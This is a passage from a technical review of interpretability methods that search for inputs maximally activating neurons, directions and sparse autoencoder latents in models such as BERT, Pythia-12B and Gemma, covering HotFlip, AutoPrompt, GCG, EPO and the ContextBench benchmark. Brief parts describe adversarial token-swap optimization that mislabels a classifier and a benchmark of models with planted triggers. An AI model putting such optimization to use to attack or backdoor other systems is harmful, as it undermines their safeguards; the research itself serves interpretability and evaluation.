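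Stronger evidence comes from models such as GPT-2, in which each vector depends only on the current token and earlier ones. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in such models, under standard conditions on training, different texts produce different hidden states with probability one. A complete set of hidden states therefore corresponds to exactly one text. Their algorithm recovers that text from left to right, using the gradient to decide which tokens to try first and checking each one against the saved vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. An older gradient method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none of them and took well over an hour for each, so a detailed target is evidently not enough if the search is poor. The proof does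 not cover BERT, and the algorithm depends on solving one position before moving on to the next.

The words that the search got wrong might also reveal something about BERT. In fairly early layers, the search returned seemingly random words in place of "for", "and" and commas. In some layers, it returned "interests", "reflect" and "venues" in place of "duties", "include" and "sites". Bäuerle and Wexler infer that connecting words matter less to BERT's understanding of a sentence, and that the model moves from details to more general concepts.

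Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, found similar errors in GPT-2 but explain them differently. They optimized one embedding at a time to match the last layer's saved hidden state, then looked for a nearby token that reproduced it. The tokens they most often got wrong were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such common words lie close together, so a small remaining error is enough to make the search pick the wrong one. When they doubled the number of steps and checked up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, the share of ten-token texts they recovered exactly rose from 66.9% to 97.5%, so the hidden states had contained words that the weaker search missed.

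This may not be what happened in BERT, where the replacements looked random rather than like near neighbours. Common words also top almost any list of errors because they occur so often. But the GPT-2 result shows that a word can be missing from a reconstruction even though the layer still represents it, so a missing word is weak evidence that the model has discarded it.

In their last experiment, Bäuerle and Wexler altered the saved activations before reconstructing the sentence. They trained a linear classifier to separate BERT's vectors for "he" from those for "she", which gave them a direction from one pronoun to the other. They then shifted only the saved vector at a pronoun's position along this direction. In an example from the fourth layer, "her" became "his" elsewhere in the sentence. The word "baseball" did not change to something more stereotypically female or male, a change they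 had considered a possible sign of stronger bias. They describe the results of all their experiments as neither completely reproducible nor predictable.

### Feature textualization

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the input consist of words. They objected that Gumbel-softmax cannot find a neuron's best input when that input lies between words or far from all of them. Their method, *feature textualization*, finds the vector that most activates a neuron and then checks whether any word is close to it.

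Baeumel and her coauthors gave BERT an input with one free position between its two special tokens. At that position, they optimized a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with no limits on their size or sign. BERT's embedding table converted the list into a vector of 768 numbers. This is the same kind of search as the unconstrained one that did worse than corpus search on Imaginet, except that they did not convert the result into a word before measuring the activation. They used plain gradient ascent for 5,000 steps, without penalties, on 924 neurons, 77 chosen at random from each layer. For comparison, they also tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded which one activated each neuron most.

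The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best word for each neuron averaged 1.28, about 3% of that. The vectors were only 1.3 times as long as the embeddings of those words, so their length does not explain the gap. The gap was largest in the early layers, because activations from the optimized vectors fell with depth while those from the best words hardly changed.

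The optimized vectors also did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word embedding was 0.124, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". With random embeddings, the best match in a vocabulary of this size would typically reach about 0.15, so 0.124 is no sign of a connection. For one neuron in the last layer, the nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most, so it would nearly always be the wrong label.

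### From single neurons to groups

Information in a neural network is usually spread over many neurons, so Baeumel and colleagues next asked how many it takes to recover a word. For each of 100 target words, they found the group of neurons that responded most to it. They then optimized a vector to maximize the group's average activation and checked whether the target was the word nearest to the vector. The results below are for groups chosen by relative activation, a neuron's activation for the target word divided by its highest activation for any word.

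| Neurons in group | Target is the nearest word | Average similarity to target | Vector's activation relative to target word's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.008 | 8.3 times |
| 100 | 48% | 0.085 | 2.8 times |
| 250 | 67% | 0.207 | 1.9 times |
| 450 | 65% | 0.266 | 1.7 times |

With 250 neurons, the nearest words to the vector for "hilltop" were "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon". When the target was not the nearest word, the nearest words were often random and included many symbols. Groups chosen by absolute activation did worse, with 36% correct for 250 neurons and 53% for 450.

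Baeumel and her coauthors suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. But they chose each cluster because its neurons responded to the target word, so the objective already contained a lot of information about that word. As in the reconstruction of a whole layer, the vector has to suit many neurons at once, and the word's own embedding does. The researchers concede that this may seem circular, but they intended the experiment partly to check that the method can find a word when there is one to find, which it does about two thirds of the time.

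The experiment is weaker evidence about how many neurons encode a word. The failure with ten neurons may show only that constraining ten activations leaves the search too much freedom, since the vectors it found activated those neurons about eight times as strongly as the target word did. A third of the groups of 250 neurons also failed, and the researchers conjecture that those neurons did not encode the target. But if the search's success or failure determines whether a group counts as encoding a word, the experiment cannot test the method. Groups of the same size chosen at random, or for a different word, would have made a useful comparison.

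### A weak search or the wrong neurons

Baeumel and colleagues call their paper a "cautionary tale" about interpreting single neurons. They conclude that single neurons do not encode words. They also warn against explaining a neuron by the word that activates it most, because that word produces only 3% of the neuron's maximum possible activation.

The 3% figure is a fair criticism only if the unconstrained maximum is the right standard. Text never gives BERT inputs like the optimized vectors, which occupied a separate region from the word embeddings in a two-dimensional plot. An activation of 42.5 that no word comes near therefore tells us little about how the neuron responds to text. Plain gradient ascent on GoogLeNet also produces very high activations and unrecognizable inputs, yet many of that network's neurons respond to things people can name. The researchers acknowledge that their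 vectors may be adversarial inputs. In early experiments, penalties meant to pull the vectors towards words did make them more similar to words, but the paper gives no figures.

The two projects on BERT failed for different reasons. Bäuerle and Wexler's search often could not match the activation of a sentence they already had, so the problem was the optimizer. Baeumel and her coauthors easily raised activations, but they did not constrain their search to stay near inputs that BERT could receive.

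The neurons may have been unsuitable too. Baeumel and her coauthors studied the 768 outputs that each layer adds to the residual stream. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found such neurons in BERT no easier to interpret than random directions. The experiment also used single words, so it could not detect a neuron that responds to a phrase or to a word's role in a sentence. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, favours sparse autoencoder latents over neurons because they are more precise targets.

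Baeumel and her coauthors had run every word in the vocabulary through the model, so they could have tested the neurons more directly by checking whether the twenty words that most activate each neuron share a meaning. If they do, the neuron was a reasonable choice and the unconstrained search failed to find what it responds to. If the words have nothing in common, a better optimizer is unlikely to make the neuron's response to single words easier to understand. The paper lists the words nearest to the optimized vectors for several neurons, but not the words that activated those neurons most.

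## Token swaps with a fluency penalty on Pythia-12B, 2024

Bäuerle and Wexler's searches on BERT worked mostly with blends of tokens, and activation fell when the blends were replaced with real tokens. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by using only real tokens. Their search changes one token of a prompt at a time and uses the gradient only to suggest which changes to test. For each of two neurons in the language model Pythia-12B, it found prompts that produced stronger activation than any text in a large sample of the model's training data. For one of the two neurons, some of these prompts were about as predictable as ordinary writing.

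### Estimating every swap at once

The search depends on a calculation that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed in *HotFlip* for a news classifier that processes text character by character. They used it to look for the single characters whose replacement would do most to make the classifier mislabel an article. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of an article about a South African township from world news to science and technology. The same calculation works for tokens.

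Let x be the one-hot vector for the token at one position in a prompt, and let M be the embedding table, so that the token's embedding is e = xM. Backpropagation gives ∇ₑf, the gradient of the activation with respect to this embedding. Since the lookup is now a multiplication, the chain rule carries the gradient one step further back, to x. The entry for token b is

g_b = m_b · ∇ₑf

where m_b is b's row in the embedding table. The full list, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, is the *token gradient*.

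Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry of x from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the activation changed at a constant rate along the way, the effect of the swap would be

f(with b) − f(with a) ≈ g_b − g_a

With a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 possible swaps. Measuring their effects directly would take 600,000 runs of the model, but they can all be estimated with one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication.

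The token gradient gives every token in the vocabulary a full estimate in every round, even if the token did badly earlier, whereas in the softmax relaxation a token whose weight has fallen close to zero receives almost no gradient.

The toy vocabulary on which annealing failed illustrates the difference. Its tokens are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), and the unit's activation is the smaller of the two numbers, so C is the best token. If the prompt contains A, the activation is 0 and ∇ₑf is (0, 1), so the estimated gain is 1 for B and 0.4 for C. The estimate for C is correct, but switching to B would not increase the activation. The activation rises to 0.5 halfway from A to B and then falls back to 0, and the gradient at A reflects only the rise.

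A search that relied only on the estimate would therefore choose B, while one that used the estimate to shortlist tokens and then measured each one's activation would choose C.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used this two-stage method in *AutoPrompt* to find words that help a model such as BERT fill in a blank correctly. For one position at a time, they estimated the effect of every token in the vocabulary, ran the model on the most promising few, and kept the best one. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best words they found to add after the review were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these words, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. The search objective included nothing to make the words readable.

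In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), Jones, Dragan and colleagues tried to improve the estimate by averaging the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one. They did this because a gradient describes the function near one point, and another token's embedding may be far away. Averaging worked better in their experiments.

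Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, chooses its candidates more randomly. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, each step computes the token gradient for the whole prompt and shortlists the most promising tokens. It then generates a batch of candidate prompts, each with a random shortlisted token at a random position. The model processes all the candidates, and the best one becomes the prompt for the next step.

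### A penalty for unlikely text

Fluent texts are a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences, so a search for the highest activation alone nearly always ends in gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for unpredictable text. For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximized

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here m(t≤ᵢ) is a language model's prediction after the first i tokens, and H is the cross-entropy of the next token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9. Dividing the sum by n gives the average cross-entropy of the prompt.

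The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation. With λ = 1, a loss of one unit of activation is offset by lowering the average cross-entropy by one, which divides the perplexity by about 2.7.

Thompson and colleagues studied Pythia-12B and also used it to measure fluency. A different model with the same tokens can measure fluency instead, and they found that larger models led to prompts that were easier to understand. To interpret the fluency scores, they measured the cross-entropy of 12-token passages from the Pile, the collection of English text Pythia was trained on. The average was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. That average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above it to about 121. These perplexities are high because the model has little context for the first few tokens of such a short passage. Thompson and colleagues treated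 a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as within the range of ordinary text.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

The right value of λ is hard to choose in advance. It depends on how large a unit's activations are and on how much readability the researcher is willing to give up. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, avoids the choice by searching with eight values at once:

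1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens. Give each prompt its own λ, from 0.1 to 10 in equal ratios (roughly 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10).
2. For each prompt, compute the token gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
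5. Run the model on all 256 children. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the child with the highest L_λ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds.

With a single prompt and λ = 0, this is the same as GCG. All 256 children are candidates for every value of λ, so the eight searches are not independent. A child of the most fluent prompt can take the place for high activation, and one child can take several places. When Thompson and colleagues required a different child in each of the eight places, the results were much worse.

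EPO and GCG both often get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves. EPO therefore restarts from one prompt every 30 rounds. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that λ, and discards the other seven. This makes the prompts worse at first, but ten rounds later they are usually better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

Each search tests 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 candidates and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU. Without the token gradient, testing all 600,000 possible swaps for one prompt in one round would take nearly eight times as many model runs as the whole search.

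Each round tests only 32 of the 6,144 swaps in a prompt's 12 shortlists. Any particular swap has about a 0.5% chance of being tested, so two runs from the same starting prompts can soon diverge. Shorter shortlists made the search converge faster, but on much less fluent prompts. Thompson and colleagues suggest starting with short shortlists and lengthening them as the search proceeds, though they did not tune their settings systematically.

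The gradient can also be a poor guide to fluency. As Jones and colleagues point out, the gradient with respect to a token's embedding reflects how well the token predicts the ones after it, but not how well the earlier tokens predict it. For the last token in a text, this gradient is zero, however odd the token is. They took the missing part directly from the model's predictions, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. Thompson and colleagues thought that computing the fluency term separately would probably be more reliable, but kept a single gradient to avoid adding another setting. In either case, step 5 measures each child's cross-entropy exactly, so a poor estimate can waste candidates but can't make an unlikely prompt count as fluent.

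### The Pareto frontier of one neuron

A run produces a set of prompts rather than a single best one. A prompt belongs to the *Pareto frontier* if no other prompt in the run has both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. Along the frontier, prompts with higher activation also have higher cross-entropy, which means they are less fluent.

Thompson and colleagues print the frontiers for six neurons. This one belongs to neuron 5 in layer 27, with the cross-entropy calculated from the perplexity:

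| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 24.80 | 3.21 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 28.94 | 3.37 |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 38.12 | 3.64 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 61.87 | 4.13 |
| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 100.81 | 4.61 |
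| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 1,204.42 | 7.09 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 1,558.63 | 7.35 |

The highest-scoring prompt depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, it is the last prompt, at 4.59 − 0.1 × 7.35 = 3.86. With λ = 1, it is the third, and with λ = 10, the second. The first would score highest only if λ were above 15. A search using only λ = 0.1 would have produced a sentence about poker and JLO, with no sign that the neuron also responds to much more natural text.

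Comparing neighbouring prompts on the frontier can also show which tokens matter. The first two prompts differ only in their last token. Replacing the full stop with "m" raises the activation from about zero to 2.27 and hardly affects the perplexity, so the last token matters. The other five prompts also end in "m", but they are not independent evidence. After a restart, every prompt in the population descends from a single survivor, so they may share the token only because they inherited it.

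"I think Jace is the surprise m" also shows that low cross-entropy does not guarantee a meaningful text. The prompt containing it has a cross-entropy well within the normal range for the Pile, but it breaks off mid-word. The Pile passages used for comparison are also fragments, cut at 12 tokens, and can end mid-word too.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, ran into a similar limit when they used EPO to find prompts that make models less sycophantic. They searched for prompts whose activations pointed away from a sycophancy direction, the average difference between the model's activations on examples with and without sycophancy. The most effective prompts were often fragmentary, incoherent or a mixture of languages. They therefore treat cross-entropy as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training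 data, not how readable it is. Starting the search from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect.

### Output tokens and six neurons

Thompson and colleagues began with units whose meaning they already knew, as Simonyan and colleagues had done with ImageNet classes. They chose a target word and maximized the difference between the model's score for that word as the next token and its score for the most likely alternative. When the difference is positive, the model predicts the target. They rejected any prompt containing the target, because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word several times.

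For the target "grand", one prompt was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. The prompt suits the word in both topic and grammar, since the natural continuation is "grand opening". For "dog", the most fluent prompt that succeeded was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which begins with the French word for animals. It had a difference of 0.97 and a perplexity of 91. Higher differences soon required much higher perplexity. Towards the end of the frontier for "dog", raising the difference from 4.57 to 4.62 nearly tripled the perplexity, from 6,718 to 18,840.

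They then studied individual neurons in the layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. To avoid favouring neurons that were easy to interpret, they took neuron 0 in layer 2, neuron 1 in layer 7, and so on up to neuron 5 in layer 27, with one run for each.

The prompts do not make it obvious what most of these neurons detect. For the layer 12 neuron, the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 contained "but has not escaped entirely un" and had an activation of 4.95. For the layer 7 neuron, the highest activation below that limit was only 0.22, but the next prompt on its frontier reached 1.98 at a perplexity of 112, which is within one standard deviation of average text. A fixed limit of 100 would have excluded this prompt, with nine times the activation, and made the search look like a failure.

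Thompson and colleagues also tested which tokens in a prompt mattered. At each position, they tried 32 replacement tokens from the gradient's shortlist and measured the activation with each. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only some replacements do, several tokens can produce a strong activation there. The layer 2 neuron depended on the tokens near the end of its prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier ones. Poerner and colleagues' phrases for Imaginet lacked this kind of test.

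### The "example" neuron

The most detailed results concern the neuron that responds to "i.e." and "for example". Thompson and colleagues call it L10.N5, because it is neuron 5 in layer 10, and they ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. Other ways of introducing an example, such as "eg" and "so if", also excited it strongly. These are some of the prompts, in order of cross-entropy:

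| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
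| Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 |

The first prompt is slightly more predictable than the average passage from the Pile, and a person could have written it. It is a clear improvement on the word lists from Imaginet and the gibberish from BERT.

The neuron also responded to misspellings, such as "exmaple", "Exsample" and "exam ple" split over two lines, so it does not depend on one exact token. A nearly unreadable prompt ending in "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example", reached 7.64. Both kinds of input are rare in English text, so finding them through dataset search would take a large corpus. They are useful to researchers because people do misspell words and write in Spanish.

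Besides "i.e. for example", Thompson and colleagues found other combinations of phrases that strongly activated the neuron, such as "example f.ie.". They suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and responds more strongly when more than one is present.

The prompts in the table are weak evidence for it, however. The phrase "so for example" ends one prompt with an activation of 7.34 and another with 10.13, so the words before a phrase can change the activation by almost 3. The three stacked prompts have activations from 6.71 to 8.85, no higher than those of the prompts with a single ordinary phrase. The strongest prompt reached 10.16 and ended in "example,". Testing whether stacking helps would require adding the second phrase while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

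The label "example neuron" also fits only the upper part of the neuron's range. Above an activation of 5, nearly all the prompts contained a phrase related to examples. Below 5, many prompts were unrelated to examples, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they left these out of their analysis. Searching for the strongest input reveals little about this lower range.

### Comparison with 500 million tokens, and between runs

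Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million tokens of the Pile for the 64 passages that most activated L10.N5. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than these passages, so allowing stranger text does not fully explain the extra activation. EPO also found prompts with still higher activations and much higher cross-entropies, well outside the range of the dataset examples.

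But the model trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), and the search covered only 1/600 of them. A larger search would probably have narrowed the gap. The 60 runs of EPO also took more than three hours of computing time for this one neuron.

Results varied widely between runs. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. In the worst runs, the search never reached the level at which the neuron responds mainly to examples, so a researcher who had run EPO only once could have missed what the neuron is known for. The six neurons discussed above had only one run each, and some of their frontiers may be far below what a better run would find.

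Thompson and colleagues identify one cause of the variation. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation. The search therefore rejects each swap, even though making both would improve the prompt. They suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens, and also averaging gradients at several neighbouring tokens, as Jones and colleagues do.

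The variation does help in one way, since the prompts from different runs give a rough idea of the variety of inputs that excite a unit. For image networks, Olah and colleagues had added a diversity term to get this effect deliberately. Thompson and colleagues hoped for a version that would find prompts activating the same neuron through different internal routes.

### A neuron that remained unexplained

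For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the strongest passage in the dataset, which had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. However, the prompts had little in common and did not lead to a successful interpretation of the neuron. Some contained words for parts of a system, such as "nodal", "modules", "element" and "subsystem". Others contained list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" also caused a strong response. As is common in early layers, the neuron responded mainly to the last few tokens.

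This neuron responded to several unrelated things even at its highest activations, whereas L10.N5 responded to one kind of thing at its highest. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the neuron's behaviour was not easy to decipher and that the optimized prompts gave only a little evidence about its function. The prompts were made of real tokens and activated the neuron more strongly than the dataset text did, so neither of the problems on BERT explains this failure. The likely cause is the neuron itself, which may have no single meaning that a better search could find.

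### Random directions in the residual stream

The last experiment measured the search's power on a larger set of units, without trying to interpret them. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28. The activation for a direction v was

((x_L(t) − μ) / σ) · v

where x_L(t) is the residual stream vector at layer L, which has 5,120 entries in Pythia-12B. Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts the entries on a common scale.

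Some directions are much easier to activate than others. To make results comparable across directions, the researchers ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens for each direction and expressed every result as the number of standard deviations above these prompts' average activation. They then compared the best random prompt with the best text in 100 million tokens of the Pile and the best prompt from EPO.

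EPO reached the highest activations with no limit on cross-entropy. It was far more efficient than trying random prompts. If activations followed a normal distribution, finding an activation 7.5 standard deviations above the average would take trillions of random prompts. EPO worked at every layer, though less well in the middle ones.

When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, dataset search did slightly better than EPO, though the results were broadly similar. The comparison somewhat favored dataset search, because they considered passages from the Pile ordinary text by definition and did not apply the limit to them. A few of these passages presumably exceeded it. Dataset search also drew on many more candidates, since 100 million tokens contain more than 8 million separate 12-token passages, over 100 times the number of candidates in a run of EPO.

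On these directions, EPO's higher activations came from prompts outside the range of ordinary text. This qualifies the paper's claim that dreaming consistently achieves higher activations than dataset examples. On L10.N5, however, EPO did better at the same level of fluency, perhaps because the search could combine several signals of an example in one prompt, while a random direction may not respond to any recognizable set of signals. The reason remains uncertain because the two comparisons also differed in number of runs and dataset size.

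Thompson and colleagues described EPO as the first successful algorithm for fluent dreaming in language models, and recommended applying it to sparse autoencoder latents next. Researchers have since done so, and have added insertions, deletions and swaps based on the model's own predictions. *ContextBench* used a second language model to rewrite prompts during the search. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, reaches higher activations than EPO on most of the latents they tested.

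## Fluent inputs for sparse autoencoder latents, 2024 and 2025

Neuron 1000 in Pythia-12B remained unexplained, probably because it has no single meaning. Sparse autoencoder latents should have this problem less often. In 2024, five researchers tried EPO on latents from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The prompts it produced mostly resembled the dataset text that activated the same latents, though several exposed flaws in the search.

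*ContextBench*, a larger comparison from 2025, was the first benchmark for methods that find fluent inputs of this kind, though earlier work had used EPO on latents. It also includes models with planted triggers, so the researchers knew what a successful search should find.

### A legalization latent in GPT-2 Small

The five researchers began with latent 234 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. They picked it because its number has three consecutive digits, and it seemed to respond to text about legalizing or decriminalizing something. Using Thompson and colleagues' code, they found a mostly readable prompt on the first try that activated the latent more than any text in their own dataset. But that dataset had only about 3 million tokens, compared with the 500 million that Thompson and colleagues searched for the "example" neuron, so its highest activation was much easier to exceed.

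For Gemma, they wrote a new version of EPO. In each of 750 rounds, it tested 128 candidates for each of eight fluency penalties, or 768,000 in total, ten times as many as in a run on Pythia. It drew new tokens from Gemma's next-token predictions and usually kept only those that the token gradient also favoured. It could also change several tokens at once, and with 20-token prompts each candidate had one or two extra changes on average. This could help with the two-token words that had trapped some of the searches on Pythia.

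### Exciting two latents at one token

The researchers also looked for a prompt that would activate the legalization latent and a Wonder Woman latent at the same token. Adding the two activations together would let the search raise one and ignore the other, as happened with the bell pepper and the candle in image networks. They tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on a formula that strongly rewards balance. Leaving out a small offset, it is

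S(a, b) = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the two activations, with negative values replaced by zero. The offset is a constant added to each activation first, so that a slightly negative one still has a gradient. For three pairs of activations with the same sum, the formula gives:

| First latent | Second latent | Sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
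| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

The search found a prompt that strongly activated both latents at the token "Wonder", but only when the fluency penalty was very low. Neither latent reached its maximum. For comparison, the researchers spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt themselves. Their best attempt, about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis, ended in "Wonder-weed". The Wonder Woman latent activated on the first half of that word and the legalization latent on the second, but no single token activated both.

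The choice of latents may matter more than the formula. Cardoso and colleagues later used a similar objective and found that some pairs of latents cannot be combined, especially when both respond only to a narrow set of tokens. They had more success pairing a narrow latent with one that stays active over a whole passage. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to words like "bit" and "little", the optimized prompt ended in "Avengers is bits".

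### A wrong label and some misleading scores

The researchers took most of the Gemma latents from their earlier work and had quickly labeled each one based on its top dataset examples and its Neuronpedia description. One of the latents related to refusals seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited. But the optimized prompts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

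That is a reason to be cautious about the label, but it does not establish that the latent detects meetings, since the theme may have come from one earlier prompt. A better test would compare texts that mention a prohibition but no meeting with texts that mention a meeting but no prohibition.

Some words in the prompts reflected the fluency penalty more than the latents. At the start of a text, Gemma assigned most of its probability to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". The penalty therefore favoured prompts that began with these fragments, even when the search did not draw its candidates from the model's predictions. The researchers solved this by placing Gemma's usual chat prefix before every prompt. The first words then made sense but were not very varied.

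Another fragment, "shenan", appeared in a strong prompt for a latent that responds to repeated tokens, although "shenan" was not repeated. The researchers suspected that the search chose it because the latent's direction also raises the model's score for "shenan" as the next token. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so if a direction raises a token's score, that token's embedding also points partly along the direction. The embedding is part of the residual stream from the start.

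The quantity they maximized made this more likely. They used the dot product of the residual stream with the latent's decoder direction, which put all latents on the same scale, instead of the latent's actual activation. The two can differ considerably. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is (1, 0) and its encoder computes h₁ − 0.75h₂ from a residual stream vector (h₁, h₂). For the vector (6, 8), the dot product is 6, but the encoder's result is 6 − 6 = 0, so the latent is inactive. A search that maximizes the dot product could still settle on an input that produces this vector.

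Some of the prompts that most strongly activated a latent for the word "quite" were little more than that word repeated many times. The fluency penalty does not rule out such prompts, because repetition can be very predictable. The researchers therefore displayed more fluent prompts that activated the latent less strongly.

### Choosing latents and a fluency range

*ContextBench* contains 205 latents, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and 103 from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose them by hand from the later layers, leaving out those active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. They sorted the chosen latents by three properties that they expected to affect how hard a latent is to activate with fluent text. The examples below are hypothetical latents from the paper.

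| Property | Example at one end | Example at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Density: how often the latent is active | Rarely, on Danish text | Often, on numerals |
| Vocabulary diversity: how many different words activate it | Only the word "off" | Words that express a joyful mood |
| Locality: how much text it responds to at once | A single question mark | A whole passage in capitals |

Each property has three levels, and the benchmark includes at least four latents for each of the 27 combinations. This keeps latents for single words from dominating the benchmark, but the latents are not a random sample, because the researchers deliberately looked for interesting ones.

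For each method, they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 and kept the strongest. The lower limit excludes text that is predictable because it repeats itself, and the upper limit excludes gibberish. They found that this range roughly matched human-written text. The upper limit is generous, however, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues used a limit of 6, and even their prompt about poker and JLO, at 7.09, would fall within the new range. The scales are not directly comparable, because Gemma and Pythia tokenize text differently and these prompts had 36 tokens instead of 12.

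To test cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, researchers had five people rate 80 texts from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, so people nearly always found the more predictable texts more fluent. The texts came from a separate story-editing task, 20 from each of four methods. Some methods produce much more fluent text than others, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between methods rather than between texts from the same method. The correlation also does not show where to set the upper limit on cross-entropy.

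### Two ways to rewrite prompts during the search

EPO changes a prompt one token at a time, which makes it hard to replace an awkward phrase with a natural one. *ContextBench* introduced two variants that occasionally rewrite much more of the prompt.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives a second language model, GPT-4o, the current prompts and their activations. GPT-4o writes new prompts, including paraphrases of the strongest ones and prompts that test different ideas about what activates the latent. The program cuts or pads these to the right length and adds them to the population, and EPO continues. GPT-4o does not receive a description of the latent, so it can learn about the latent only from the prompts EPO has found.

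EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the program measures the latent's activation at each token and keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest values. It also keeps each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, and LLaDA replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this keeps the 9 tokens with the highest activations and about 7 others, and replaces about 20.

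A token with low activation can still be necessary for another token's activation. One of the Gemma latents in the 2024 experiments responded to "and" between opposites, as in "left and right". Keeping "and" but replacing "left" would break up the pair of opposites that the latent responds to. Choosing additional tokens at random gives words like "left" some chance of being kept.

A 150-round search with EPO alone takes about two and a half minutes on one GPU. LLaDA adds about 6 seconds, and GPT-4o adds about 20.

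### How the methods compared

The researchers compared these methods with GCG, top-activating dataset examples from Neuronpedia, and GPT-4o alone. Used alone, GPT-4o received the dataset examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent, then wrote text meant to activate it. The results below cover only the 102 Gemma latents. Each percentage is the share of latents on which the row's method achieved a higher activation than the column's.

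| Method | Dataset examples | GPT-4o | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO | 95.9% | 97.3% | 92.4% | – |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | – | 17.9% | 2.7% |

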